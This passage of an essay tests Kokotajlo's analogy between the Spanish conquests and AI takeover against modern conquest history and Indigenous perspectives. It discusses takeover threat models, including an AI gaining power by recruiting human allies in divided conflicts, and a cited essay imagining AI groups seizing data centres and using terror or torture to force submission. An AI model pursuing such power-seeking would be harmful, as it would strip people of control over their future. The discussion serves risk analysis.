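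Mejias finds Navarrete's approach productive but adds that the benefits and burdens of the alliances were shared very unevenly, so many people on the winning side still lost out. He writes that European colonizers exploited existing conflicts, often with the help of local elites, and made them worse by adding race, though they did not invent forced labor or the seizure of land. Some of the Indigenous people in the conquering armies had not chosen to be there. When Pedro de Alvarado marched into what is now Ecuador in 1534, he took people he had forcibly recruited in Guatemala and Nicaragua, and many of them died in the snow of the Andes. The Tlaxcalans chose to ally with Cortés, but if his letter is accurate, they did so after he had burned their villages.

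## What remains of the AI argument once the history is corrected

None of these historians asked whether an argument like Kokotajlo's would still hold without the heroic story. Kokotajlo tried to check it himself. His essay had attracted a lot of attention and he felt he should rely on more than Wikipedia, so he read Prescott's histories of Mexico and Peru, which Wikipedia had recommended. The 2020 online discussion of his reading is one of the few places where someone who knew the newer history raised it directly with a person using a conquest analogy about AI.

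### Checking the essay against Prescott

Before he started the book, Kokotajlo published a list of predictions with probabilities, because he knew how easily people interpret new facts as support for what they already thought. Another reader liked the probabilities but found the scoring criteria vague. After finishing the book, Kokotajlo graded his own predictions, mostly in his own favor.

Before reading Prescott, Kokotajlo was 80 percent confident he would conclude that Cortés had more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without smallpox. Afterward, he put the chance definitely above one in ten and possibly above one in two. Prescott gave no death tolls, but he described the disease ravaging Tlaxcala as well and named prominent Tlaxcalans who died. Kokotajlo decided that disease had mattered in Peru mainly because it thinned the Inca armies and set off the civil war.

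Some of what Kokotajlo read surprised him. The Mexica had gathered such good intelligence on Cortés from the moment he arrived that Kokotajlo became less sure how far ahead the Spaniards had been in relevant knowledge. He had expected steel armor to be the most important technology but now ranked horses above it. He also added ships to his list, because the small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan might have been necessary for victory.

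Kokotajlo's main reason for discounting smallpox is weak, however. He wrote that Cortés "actually ruled all Mexico for several months before the disease arrived," but Townsend thinks Cortés mostly invented those months of rule through a captive emperor. Kokotajlo's other reasons were that the epidemic also killed Cortés's allies and that the Mexica replaced the ruler who died of it with one who seemed just as competent. Townsend also doubts that disease decided the war, so Kokotajlo may well have been right. But he had set out to test his essay against a proper history, and on this point he relied on Prescott, who relied on Cortés's own letters. Prescott's work may also have been one of the "three giant history books" that restored Kokotajlo's confidence in the essay.

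### "They didn't"

One commenter objected to the choice of book. He linked to a reading list on *Metaphor Hacker*, a blog about metaphor, language and education, and called the list his own, which identifies him as the blog's writer, Dominik Lukeš. Lukeš said that historians of Prescott's time usually slanted their accounts and lacked many of the documents now available. He thought Prescott had the main events right, but that they did not mean at the time what they might seem to mean today. He suggested Restall as an easy start and Thornton for a comprehensive history.

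The reading list *So you think you have a historical analogy?* (2019) seems well suited to Kokotajlo. Lukeš recommends it to rationalists, economists and futurists, whose remarks about history on podcasts make him cringe, and to anyone who bases analogies on what they learned in school. He concedes that the books "all bring new biases into the picture" and expects later historians to revise them. But he argues that together they are harder to dismiss as outliers than any one of them alone, because they come from different disciplines and support one another. One of them, James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, is mostly about the earliest states. Scott estimates that until four hundred years ago, hunter-gatherers, herders and other people outside state control still occupied a third of the globe. Lukeš concludes from this that a ruler who held a capital might control very little of the country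 around it.

Kokotajlo was less optimistic after reading the list. He complained that the recommended books were "arguably more tendentious than the one from 1830," since Prescott had at least been trying mainly to recount events rather than argue for an overarching lesson. Restall still seemed worth reading to him, because he partly believed some of the seven myths, and Thornton looked even better. He said he already believed everything in the passages Lukeš had quoted from Thornton.

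The complaint has some merit. A book with "seven myths" in its title tells the reader in advance what to conclude, and Edgerton had accused Restall of setting up straw men. But a narrative can be just as slanted without a stated thesis. Prescott's account of Cortés ruling Mexico reads as plain recounting, but it originated with Cortés himself.

Lukeš made this point more generally. He withdrew the word "tendentious" and called the older histories "unreflective" instead. He argued that every account involves selection and emphasis, and that the newer historians at least know they have a point of view. Kokotajlo agreed that it was wise to read several perspectives, but maintained that some historians are less biased than others and that those who try to be less biased often succeed, at least partly. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer Townsend to Prescott on Mexico, because she keeps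 asking what each witness had to gain.

Lukeš then challenged the question behind the essay, which is how the Europeans came to conquer the Americas and India. His answer was "They didn't." He said the question only makes sense to people who picture something like Germany taking over Poland or France and who already know how things stood centuries later. He pointed out that in 1800 China and India were still major powers, Europeans in Africa mostly depended on the goodwill of local rulers, and nobody expected how the world would look in 1890.

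This puzzled Kokotajlo. He thought the Spaniards had more or less enslaved large numbers of people, suppressed their religions and destroyed their temples, and that the silver mines at Potosí were "basically hell on earth." He asked in what meaningful sense the Spanish had *not* conquered New Spain within a decade or so. Lukeš accepted the description of the mines but said that the miners were a small fraction of the population. He argued that Cortés and Pizarro had destroyed two fairly new and hugely unpopular empires with the help of local allies, and had never achieved anything like the control that the Nazis had in Poland. The Spaniards had much less success against the Maya, whose political divisions made them more resilient. The Portuguese became one minor power among many in India and achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China. Lukeš concluded that calling such men conquerors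 is "essentially just buying into their propaganda."

Lukeš is convincing about how little of the map the Spaniards governed, but less convincing about what this implies. The number of people in the mines measures only one kind of suffering, and Spain could take a great deal from the Americas without governing most of their people. Within a generation, it was extracting enough wealth to cause inflation in Europe.

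### When the window closes

Kokotajlo replied that he agreed with most of these facts but would keep the word "conqueror" anyway. He said that by Lukeš's standard, Alexander would not count as having conquered Persia, nor Genghis Khan China. He thought the British East India Company in India and the Russians in Siberia and Central Asia were closer comparisons, because their rule lasted and changed the people under it.

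Kokotajlo's justification was the "window of opportunity" for resistance. In the sense that matters to him, people have been conquered once they no longer have a realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. He asked Lukeš to imagine someone in the Americas in 1492 who hears of mysterious invaders from across the sea and wonders whether the conquest will take many decades, giving the quarreling states time to study the enemy, copy its weapons and unite, or whether events will move too fast. Kokotajlo claimed that they moved too fast, though he admitted he knew little about the history. He has the same worry about AI. If unsafe systems gain so much political, social and military power that nobody can oust them, the window has closed, and he would much rather have decades before that point than a year.

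The reply deals fairly well with the complaint that the conquest was never complete. An existential catastrophe is also a matter of permanent loss, and a loss can become permanent long before its effects are finished. But the reply also means that Kokotajlo now has to show when the loss became permanent.

In Peru, effective resistance was still possible in 1536, four years after Pizarro arrived, when Manco Inca besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco. Restall thinks the siege would probably have wiped out Pizarro's forces if other Andeans had not helped them. The Spaniards began with fewer than 1,000 Andean allies and ended with more than 4,000, after two of Manco's brothers and other nobles of his faction changed sides. For Mexico, Townsend's argument implies that there was hardly any chance to prevent conquest, since she thinks another expedition would soon have succeeded if Cortés had failed.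 So the chance to resist can last for years and be lost because of what some of the people under threat decide, or it can be gone before anyone knows there is an enemy. These situations call for very different precautions, and the history doesn't settle which of them AI would resemble.

Kokotajlo acknowledged that he might be wrong if the Spaniards had not made most people's lives much worse. They might then have stayed because too few people wanted them gone, not because nobody could remove them. This is quite a large concession, because some peoples did find Spanish rule tolerable at first, or preferable to Mexica rule, and the absence of a revolt among them is poor evidence that a revolt would have failed.

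### The argument, premise by premise

Kokotajlo has said that he wrote the essay in answer to several people, including the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, who thought that whoever takes over the world must first be stronger than the rest of it combined. Against that claim, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A small group that started with a tiny share of the world's power took control of far larger societies within a few years.
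2. Its technology and experience were better than its opponents', but not overwhelmingly so.
3. It made up the difference largely by getting local people to fight beside it and obey it.
4. An AI could have advantages of a similar kind, and could find people willing to work with it.
5. So an AI could take over without first becoming more powerful than the rest of the world combined.

Kokotajlo wrote at the top of the essay that even if he is right about the cases, they don't "prove anything about AI," though they may be suggestive.

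The correction does the most damage to the claim that a small group can defeat an empire on its own. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the 1,000 or so Spaniards in the final assault on Tenochtitlan made up between 0.5 and 1.2 percent of the force, far too few for the conquest to support that claim. The conquest still shows that a thousand people can end up in charge of a coalition that defeats an empire, but this leaves open why the smallest partner took control when its allies had a hundred times as many soldiers.

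The coalition explains only part of Cortés's success, because Spain could also keep sending ships. Kokotajlo compares Cortés's men with the troops of Tenochtitlan but leaves out Spain. With Spain included, the conquerors did not start with such a tiny share of the world's power. An AI alone on a stolen computer would be more like a shipwrecked crew than like Cortés. An AI that could keep copying itself, or that a wealthy company kept running because it was profitable, would be closer to Cortés. Both kinds of AI could be called small, but the conquest is a precedent only for the second.

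Historians disagree about whether the Spaniards' advantage was modest. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, a listener, Daniel Filan, suggested that armor Mexica weapons could not pierce was a kind of god-like power. It let the Spaniards hurt the Mexica without being hurt in return, he said. Kokotajlo partly agreed. Townsend's evidence about armor and horses also supports this view. If she is right, the Spaniards won with a fairly large advantage, which nobody doubted could happen.

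Thornton would say that the equipment mattered much less. In the passages that Lukeš quotes in *So you think you have a historical analogy?*, Thornton argues that slow-firing guns alone cannot let a small force defeat a large one. He adds that cavalry works best in large numbers against fleeing infantry, and the Spaniards had dozens of horsemen, or at most a few hundred. Native Americans also worked out countermeasures fairly quickly. This conflicts with Kokotajlo's decision to rank horses first, but it helps his argument, because the alliances must have mattered more if the equipment mattered less. Lukeš sent Kokotajlo to Thornton as a corrective, but Thornton's history suits the AI argument better than Prescott's does.

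The claim about local support is the strongest once the history is corrected. Restall describes the search for Indigenous allies as a standard procedure of Spanish conquest that Cortés did not invent. Cortés brought 200 Indigenous Cubans to Mexico. Pedro de Alvarado entered highland Guatemala in 1524 with thousands of Nahuas, expecting to find a rivalry he could use, and found one between the Kaqchikel and K'iche' Maya.

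But taking over the world would require each success to make the next one easier, and it is less clear that this happened in these conquests. In a separate discussion, a reader doubted that conquerors could quickly turn a conquered people into more soldiers. Kokotajlo answered that it had happened in all three of his cases, and that Cortés had sent Indigenous armies against neighboring states immediately after beating the Mexica. The reader took such examples to show that old rivalries may give a newcomer allies at the start of each war, but that he then has to hold what he has won, which takes a lot of resources. If each conquest made the next one easier, the reader asked, why had no empire ever covered the whole world? Others replied that empires would never grow at all if territory usually took more resources than it yielded, and that distance and weakening loyalty eventually stop them.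 The Mongols ruled perhaps 110 million people and then split in a war of succession. An AI might escape these limits because it could communicate faster than any horseman, but that argument rests on how computers work, and the conquistadors are no evidence for it.

The argument does not need European heroes to show that conquest can be fast, because it could cite the Mongols and leave out Cortés. Lukeš's own list includes Jack Weatherford's history of Genghis Khan, which credits the Mongols with subduing more land and people in twenty-five years than the Romans did in four hundred. But the Mongol case lacks the tiny party arriving from an unknown place, which is the part of the Spanish story that historians have corrected most.

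The premise about AI remains. Lukeš never disputed it, and no historian can confirm or refute it. AI takeover could still be likely even if everything Lukeš said is true. Kokotajlo could also be right about every battle but wrong about AI, since AI systems might never be able to win the allies he imagines.

### Cunning on one side, mistakes on the other

The charge of repeating a Eurocentric narrative fits Kokotajlo less well than it fits *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which portrays the weaker parties as losing all agency. He stresses the role of local allies, rejects the legend that the conquerors were taken for gods, and attributes the conquerors' skill to experience. In his exchange with Lukeš, he suggested that if all the Mexica could have spent the previous twenty years in Spain and Hispaniola as invisible observers, they would probably have crushed Cortés and many larger invasions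 after him. That prediction is incompatible with a belief that the conquerors were a superior race.

Still, Kokotajlo credits the Spaniards with "cunning," and one of his predictions about Peru was that Inca rulers would make at least three serious mistakes. He found three. Atahualpa, the Inca emperor, walked unarmed into an ambush. The Incas let Pizarro past their forts to meet him. After the capture, they obeyed an imprisoned emperor while the Spaniards stalled for time. Kokotajlo made no matching prediction about Spanish mistakes, though he knew that the Spaniards had provoked the revolt in Tenochtitlan by massacring nobles at a festival. Looking for errors on only one side will make that side seem foolish and the other clever, whatever the researcher believes about race.

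Several of the supposed mistakes also seem less like mistakes on closer examination. Atahualpa was meeting 168 men and, as Macmillan's textbook points out, had an army of about forty thousand nearby. Kokotajlo thought the Mexica should have ambushed Cortés on the causeways into their city, but according to Townsend, Moctezuma had good political reasons to avoid a battle there. Kokotajlo also thought the Mexica should have concentrated on killing Spaniards instead of trying to capture them for sacrifice, but Townsend rejects the belief that they fought this way.

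He was more careful when he graded himself. One question on his own list was whether the Mexica had been at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning. He answered "unclear," because it would be unfair to expect them to make no mistakes.

His explanation for Peru holds up better if "information" replaces "cunning." Pizarro had interviewed Cortés, while the Incas, according to Prescott, knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico. Lacking a particular piece of news doesn't make people naïve, but explanations of this kind easily turn back into judgments of character. Jared Diamond, for example, once described the great library at Salamanca as a repository of dirty tricks, because it held accounts of what generals had done to one another over thousands of years. He then called the Incas "unsophisticated and naïve" by comparison, because they had no writing.

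If the conquerors won by superior cunning, the lesson for AI is to fear a very clever machine. But if they won because they had seen such encounters before and their opponents had not, much depends on what each side can learn in advance. The defeat of the Mexica is a warning against relying on such learning, since they had watched Cortés closely from the day he landed and learned fast.

### The fall of Tenochtitlan, told from Tlaxcala

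The usual short version follows Cortés from his landing to his capture of the city. The same events can be told with the Tlaxcalans making the decisions:

In 1519 the rulers of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Mexica, learned that armed Spaniards were approaching and tested them with an ambush of about 3,000 men. The Spaniards were hard to kill, and they burned villages that had no warriors to defend them. The rulers could not risk a second powerful enemy, but they could use the Spaniards against the Mexica, so they made peace and joined the march to Tenochtitlan. A year later the Mexica drove both armies out of the city, and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans died in the retreat. The Tlaxcalans could have abandoned the surviving Spaniards, but they took them in, although the war was going badly and smallpox was soon killing Tlaxcala's own leaders. In 1521 they returned to Tenochtitlan with warriors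 from many other towns, some of whom left when the Mexica seemed to be winning and came back when the odds improved. About one soldier in a hundred was Spanish. When the city fell, Tlaxcala was rid of its enemy, and its people gained exemptions from tribute and the right to bear arms. But the Spaniards kept arriving, and in time they broke treaties they had signed with their allies.

This version is no more certain than the usual one, since it still relies partly on Cortés's letters and on inferring the Tlaxcalans' reasons from what they did. But in this version the Tlaxcalans, rather than Cortés, make the important choice, because only they could grant him an alliance.

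Applied to AI, this account suggests paying attention to people who face a dangerous rival. A government losing a war, or a company about to lose its market, might hand an AI system more and more control because refusing looks worse. Its leaders could do so without being foolish, and they might be right about the immediate danger. They might even do well out of it for a long time, as the Tlaxcalans did compared with the Mexica. Kokotajlo already describes humans with AI advisers fighting other humans, but he focuses on how the advisers end up ruling. The Tlaxcalan case helps explain why people would accept such advisers in the first place.

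The account gives no reason to think that an AI would want power, or that the people who let it in could not get rid of it later. It may also make collaborating with an AI look safer than it would be. The Spaniards still needed Indigenous soldiers for further campaigns, as well as workers and tribute, so they had reasons to keep some of their bargains. An AI that could eventually run factories and armies without people would not have those reasons.

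### Conquerors in a hurry

Another writer has used Cortés to think about competition among AI systems, in an essay drafted with help from GPT-4 after eight podcast episodes on the conquest. The essay starts from the view that the Mexica could have beaten Cortés if events had gone slightly differently. He attacked with too small a force because he wanted to be the European who conquered them and could not risk waiting while others took the lead. Groups of AI systems might also attack too early, for fear of losing to rivals. A group that seized poorly defended data centers would gain an advantage over its rivals, but it would also start a war with humanity, perhaps before it was strong enough to win. Humans might therefore defeat the first AI systems that tried to conquer them.

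Human collaborators matter a great deal in this scenario because a group with human allies could strike sooner. The writer concludes that an AI with overwhelming power would have no use for cruelty, but one that was unsure of winning might torture people to make others submit, as Cortés used terror to win over the undecided. It might also keep its promises to its human allies to earn a reputation for fair dealing, and punish its opponents terribly for the same reason.

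The writer gives Indigenous people more agency than most conquest analogies do by allowing that the Mexica might have won. But the essay still describes the Mexica as strategically inferior and says Cortés exploited their myths and prophecies, a claim that owes more to sixteenth-century legend than to anything he is known to have done. It also treats the collaborators as a resource in the conqueror's plan, with no plan of their own. If the Tlaxcalans are any guide, a human group might approach an AI first, and might believe throughout that it was using the AI and not the other way around.

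The essay is also less hopeful than it first sounds. It holds that the Mexica had no realistic chance in the long run against determined European colonization, which is close to Townsend's view. Defeating Cortés would have given them time to prepare for the next expedition, and defeating a first AI would do the same for humanity. The AI argument assumes that AI systems have goals that conflict with human interests, that several of them compete, that some expect to lose ground by waiting, and that none quickly pulls far ahead of the rest. The essay lists these assumptions openly, but the history of Mexico has no bearing on any of them.

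### Doing without the analogy

If the argument depends so heavily on assumptions about AI, it might be better to debate those assumptions directly, as one critic has proposed for AI risk in general. The critic says people constantly mistake analogies for arguments and choose them for the image they call up. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, has compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which might be charming when young and tear off its owner's face as an adult. The comparison shows that a well-raised AI *could* turn on people, but it gives no reason to think that one probably would, because it doesn't establish that an AI is more like a chimpanzee than a golden retriever.

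The critic's point also applies to conquest, though none of the ten examples is one. Cortés's conquest is one possible outcome of a small party landing on a foreign coast, and someone who wanted a reassuring analogy could pick another. The critic would accept historical cases as evidence of how likely something is if someone first collected all the relevant ones, including those that don't fit the expected pattern. For conquest, that would mean counting the expeditions that starved, the Portuguese in Japan, and the European trading posts in Africa, whose walls, according to Thornton, could not withstand a determined attack by the local authorities. People would still disagree about which cases to count, since many of these traders never tried to rule anyone.

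Several readers defended analogies. One said that most people need something concrete, and suggested pairing every analogy with a plausible alternative and explaining why the first fits better. Another said that analogies convey a lot of information in a few words, so they quickly show where two people disagree. Kokotajlo and Lukeš, for example, found within a few comments that they agreed about most of the facts but disagreed about whether a slow conquest still counts as a conquest.

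A third reader thought the critic's alternative was no better. The critic sketched a future in which AI systems are everywhere, share human concepts because they learned from human writing, and improve gradually under growing oversight. The critic presented this as a picture rather than an argument, but also called it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. The reader replied that extrapolation without an explicit model is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps."

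The conquest analogy has a real weakness. The Mexica had never seen the place Cortés came from and could not examine him before he landed, whereas people build AI systems, train them on human writing and can test them before release. These tests may fail, and a system that has read so much about people might be more dangerous as a result. Either way, the outcome would depend on how people build, train and test the system, which has no counterpart in the conquest of Mexico.

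Kokotajlo's argument can be restated without any conquerors, as the claim that an AI somewhat better than people at planning and persuasion could gain control of a divided world by taking sides in its conflicts. This version does not depend on Prescott or Townsend, but it lacks the original's best reply to skeptics who say such a takeover could never happen. It has to rely on evidence about how well AI systems persuade people, how much control people hand over to them, and how easily people can take that control back.

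## Descendants of the colonized and the idea that conquest ended them

The Tlaxcalans who marched on Tenochtitlan and the Mexica who defended it both have living descendants, but conquest analogies rarely mention them. Yudkowsky and Soares's parable ends on the beach, and *Precedents for the Unprecedented* treats the story as over once the weaker party loses all agency. A reader could easily conclude that these peoples no longer exist. Critics of such stories object that this belief is false and that it has often helped those who took the land to keep it. They developed the objection in debates about American history, Aboriginal land rights and climate change, not about AI.

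### A conquest with no closing date

Restall uses "the myth of completion" for the false belief that the Spaniards quickly finished their conquest. Kokotajlo's essay comes close to this belief when it dates complete Spanish dominance in Peru to 1572. The last independent Inca state did fall that year, but Restall finds that the armed conquest of Spanish America as a whole never ended, in a passage of his book reproduced in Far Outliers' *Spanish Conquest Never Complete* (2012). The Seminoles were still fighting Spain when the United States took over Florida, and they have never formally surrendered to the United States. The Araucanians of Chile resisted into the nineteenth century. In 1847 the Maya of Yucatán pushed the colonial frontier back to where it had stood in the sixteenth century, and some of their polities lasted into the twentieth.

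The Itza Maya of what is now northern Guatemala kept their own kingdom until March 13, 1697, when Spanish troops took its island capital, Nojpeten. The attack followed more than two years of preparation and began years of further fighting, according to the publisher's description of *The Conquest of the Last Maya Kingdom*. Archaeology's *The Last Maya Kingdom* (2026) contrasts the Itzas' nearly two hundred years of defiance with the two years it took to capture Tenochtitlan, and attributes the difference partly to the Maya never having had a single central state. Thornton's observation about scattered power also applies here.

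In several of Restall's cases, an independent republic completed a conquest that Spain had left unfinished. Uruguay's president organized a massacre of the Charrúa in the 1830s, and Argentines later killed Indigenous people with machine guns.

Where Spain did rule, Restall finds that most Indigenous people went on living in their own communities for centuries. They spoke their own languages, worked their own fields and answered to their own elders, who used the colonial courts skillfully and often won. The Nahuas still called their town an *altepetl*, and Quechua speakers in the Andes called theirs an *ayllu*. The Spaniards tolerated this because most settlers were artisans and professionals, not farmers, and depended on food and labor from Indigenous people, who greatly outnumbered them. Restall concludes that from the Indigenous perspective the conquest could not be complete while the *altepetl*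 and the *ayllu* existed.

This conclusion depends partly on what "complete" means. A town that kept its elders but owed labor to a foreign king had lost a great deal, and Kokotajlo could still call it conquered in his sense if it had no realistic chance of getting rid of the Spaniards. That seems right for central Mexico but is less clear for Yucatán, where people retook most of the territory three centuries later. The date a capital was conquered can also be badly wrong for the country around it.

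### How many died and how many live

Restall uses "the myth of desolation" for the companion belief that the conquest destroyed Indigenous societies. In Dyck's summary, Restall answers that communities suffered severe depopulation, but not all were destroyed, and the survivors did not fall into anomie, a breakdown of the shared rules that hold a society together. The size of the losses makes this answer harder to believe.

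Nobody counted the people of the Americas in 1492. *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650* (Newson 1993) reviews estimates of their number. The lowest came from scholars who dismissed early Spanish accounts as exaggerated. The highest came from applying tribute records, or the death rates of well-documented epidemics, to much larger areas. Newson thinks a middle figure of 53.9 million, which the geographer William Denevan built up from regional studies, would have more support than either extreme.

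| Region | Estimated population at contact | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| The Americas | 8.4 million to 112.5 million | About 5.6 million in 1650 |
| Central Mexico | 10 million to 25 million | About 1 million |
| Peru | About 9 million | 600,000 in 1620 |

The hemisphere lost about 90 percent of its people based on Denevan's figure, a third based on the lowest estimate, and 95 percent based on the highest. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) later combined the published estimates. They calculated a population of about 60 million in 1492, close to the middle of the older range, and 56 million deaths by 1600.

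The averages hide very large regional differences. According to one study that Newson cites, about one person remained in the highlands of the central Andes in 1571 for every 3.4 at contact, compared with one for every 58 on the nearby coast. Mexico's Indigenous population began to grow again in the 1620s and 1630s, but Peru's did not until the second half of the eighteenth century.

Newson attributes the collapse to disease, killing, enslavement and ill treatment, and also to falling birth rates, which get less attention. Epidemics killed adults of childbearing age, widows and widowers took time to find new partners, and there is documentary evidence of more abortion and infanticide. A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year halves in seventy years. Newson also notes that some writers play down disease to condemn colonial rule, while others focus on disease and are reluctant to consider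 other causes.

INEGI (2025), Mexico's national statistics institute, reports that 39.2 million people identified themselves as Indigenous in its 2023 survey. CEFP, a research center of the Mexican Congress, cites another INEGI figure of 23.2 million, or 19.4 percent of people aged three and over. Because the two figures differ so much, neither should be treated as a simple headcount. Mexico's federal auditor, ASF, puts the speakers of the country's 68 Indigenous languages at about 6.9 million, less than a fifth of those who identified as Indigenous in the 2023 survey. In Peru's 2017 census about 6 million people aged twelve and over, roughly a quarter of that age group, identified as Quechua, Aymara or another Indigenous people.

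Defenders of the conquest can also cite Indigenous survival. In a webinar published by History Reclaimed, a website that defends Western history against its critics, one speaker pointed out that the main centers of the pre-Columbian population are still overwhelmingly Indigenous or mixed-race. He called this "a very important point" against the charge that Europeans tried to destroy every native and replace them. It might count against the claim that the Spaniards intended to empty Mexico. But correcting the myth of desolation should not lower anyone's estimate of the dead. A population that fell from 9 million to 600,000 did not remain intact, whoever lives there now, and the legal definition of genocide covers the destruction of a group in part as well as in whole.

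### The last Tasmanian

For more than a century, Europeans cited Tasmania as the place where colonization had wiped out an entire people. H. G. Wells, for example, wrote that immigrants had swept the Tasmanians out of existence. The British settled the island in 1803, and war, abductions and disease killed most of its several thousand inhabitants within about thirty years. The colonial government moved the survivors of its campaigns to Flinders Island, where many more died, and in 1847 moved the remaining few dozen to Oyster Cove, near Hobart.

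When Truganini, a Nuenonne woman from Bruny Island, died in 1876, colonists announced the death of the last Tasmanian. She had feared that scientists would take her body, and two years later they dug up her skeleton. The museum in Hobart exhibited it from 1904 to 1947. Her ashes were not scattered in the waters beside Bruny Island until 1976.

Truganini was not the last Aboriginal Tasmanian. Fanny Cochrane Smith, born on Flinders Island in 1834, lived until 1905, had eleven children and recorded Aboriginal songs on wax cylinders. Another community, descended from Aboriginal women and the European sealers who had taken or traded for them, lived on the islands of Bass Strait. Colonists could call Truganini the last only by excluding anyone with European ancestors. Even then they may have been wrong, since some historians think a Tasmanian woman on Kangaroo Island outlived her.

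Colonists were still considered British if they had an Irish or a German grandparent, but Aboriginal people of mixed descent were no longer considered Aboriginal. Under this rule, fewer people counted as Aboriginal with each generation, and the government could claim that there was nobody left to whom it owed anything. Officials could treat the Bass Strait islanders as poor people of mixed descent instead of as the owners of land that Britain had taken. When Aboriginal Tasmanians campaigned for land rights in the 1970s, they first had to convince other Australians that they existed.

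The 1978 documentary *The Last Tasmanian* condemned the colonists for genocide, but Aboriginal Tasmanians protested against it because its account of complete extermination left them out and undermined their claims. A sympathetic film could therefore do the same harm as a hostile one. The state parliament returned the first sites to the Aboriginal community in 1995, and in the 2021 census about 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander.

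Most writers who use a conquest analogy for AI are on the side of the colonized, as those filmmakers were. If one of them cited Tasmania as proof that a stronger civilization can exterminate a weaker one, the example would be false even though the outrage was sincere. Claims about the Caribbean need similar care. Newson writes that many native groups there had become virtually extinct by the mid-sixteenth century, yet people in Puerto Rico and elsewhere identify as Taíno today.

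### Presence

The Indigenous population of what is now the contiguous United States fell from perhaps five million to under 250,000 by about 1900. An essay in Harper's Magazine argues that leaving out this loss would be whitewashing, but that accounts of an unstoppable colonial machine support the colonizers' belief that their victory was inevitable and come close to repeating the myth of the vanishing Indian. The essay quotes the Ojibwe writer David Treuer, who needs to see Indian life as "more than a legacy of loss and pain."

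In *Aesthetics of Survivance*, the Anishinaabe writer and critic Gerald Vizenor (2009) uses the word "survivance" for what such accounts leave out, "an active sense of presence over absence, deracination, and oblivion." Beyond staying alive, it includes the continuation of stories, irony, teasing and moral courage. Its opposite is what he calls victimry, in which Native people appear only as the tragic objects of someone else's actions. He admits that theories of survivance are elusive and imprecise, and he explains it best with a court case.

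Charles Aubid was eighty-six when he testified in a federal court in Minneapolis, in a dispute over who could regulate the wild rice harvest on a Minnesota wildlife refuge. Speaking Anishinaabe through translators, he said that as a young man he had heard federal agents promise Old John Squirrel that his people would always control the harvest. The government's lawyer objected that this was hearsay. The judge agreed and told Aubid that John Squirrel was dead and that Aubid could not say what a dead man had said. Aubid pointed to the law books on the bench and shouted in English that they were full of the stories of dead white men. He asked why he should believe them if the court did not believe John Squirrel. The judge replied, "You've got me there," and went on to consider the testimony of other Anishinaabe witnesses.

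Rules against hearsay serve a purpose, since nobody can cross-examine the dead, but Aubid noticed that the court trusted the words of its own dead. For Vizenor, John Squirrel was present in the courtroom through the story, which was also a claim to the harvest. A writer who treats the colonized as if conquest had ended them misses that their past includes promises living people still want kept.

Vizenor criticizes Native authors too. He accuses Treuer of victimry for a scene in the novel *The Hiawatha* in which a deer strays into a city and runs into traffic. The deer's death, he writes, invites pity from readers who expect Native stories to be tragic. That seems a harsh judgment of one scene. But if Treuer, who objects to stories of nothing but loss, can be accused of writing one, then a few lines about the Mexica in an essay on AI will hardly satisfy Vizenor, even if they are accurate.

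### The ancestors' dystopia

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte writes about climate change, but his argument is closer to the AI debate. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), he objects to describing climate change as a coming catastrophe that will end a stable world. He argues that Indigenous peoples have already been through what many others dread, including ecosystem collapse, economic crashes, forced relocation and the breakup of cultures. In the nineteenth century the United States removed Potawatomi people from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, which changed their climate far more abruptly than global warming has.

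Whyte imagines what Anishinaabe ancestors from the early years of the United States would make of the present. They would see their descendants with "dramatically curtailed collective agency," in a country where most people have never heard of the Anishinaabe, and they would consider it a dystopia. Whyte borrows the idea from the activist Lee Sprague and presents it as speculation. He grants that the ancestors had flaws and that nobody can know exactly what they would have said. He intends the exercise to help people decide what to do now by asking what their ancestors and descendants would want from them.

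Whyte argues that stories of a universal future disaster can hide the injustice that some people already live with. He cites Mabel Gergan, Sara Smith and Pavithra Vasudevan, who think that many visions of apocalypse avoid blaming anyone in particular by making the disaster a story about human frailty in general. A critic could make the same complaint about a warning that "humanity" may soon lose control of its future, because some peoples lost most of that control to other humans generations ago.

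But Whyte's account of a people who survived but lost much of their power to decide things together supports part of the AI argument, because it is one of the clearest descriptions of what a takeover short of extinction might be like. Conquest analogies that included it would be more disturbing, because readers could ask people who live with the consequences what that is like.

The match is imperfect, since Whyte also describes people regaining power. The Menominee once used some ten million acres around the Great Lakes, and the United States confined them to a reservation about a fiftieth of that size. In the 1850s they began a sustainable timber business on their remaining land, and their forest is still unusually diverse. In the twentieth century the federal government ended its formal relations with the tribe, and Menominee leaders such as Ada Deer worked to restore them. Their history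 is a poor example of permanent loss, even though none of this returned their ten million acres.

In *The human sacrifice problem*, Lizzie Wade, a journalist who writes about archaeology, looks back at her 2018 article on the great skull rack of Tenochtitlan. She had tried to explain what the rack meant to the Mexica, but readers wrote to say that the article had made them see the conquest as a moral triumph. Wade thinks people are attached to the image of murderous Aztecs because it makes the colonial societies they live in seem deserved. She adds that the hostility she faced was aimed at her ideas and never put her in physical danger, because she is white, whereas Indigenous people still face physical colonial violence.

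Wade rejects the idea that the conquest was inevitable. Townsend, whose book she recommends, comes much closer to accepting it. Their disagreement matters for the objection about descendants because people easily assume that a defeat nobody could have prevented needs no redress. Even if Townsend is correct, it does not follow that the Spaniards were entitled to what they took, or that their successors may keep all of it.

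### What Indigenous people have said about AI

Very little published Indigenous commentary on AI addresses warnings of human extinction or the comparison with conquest. Indigenous scholars and organizations writing about AI have mostly raised existing problems, such as who controls data about their communities. Indigenous scholars have discussed comparisons with conquest more directly in the debate over the search for extraterrestrials.

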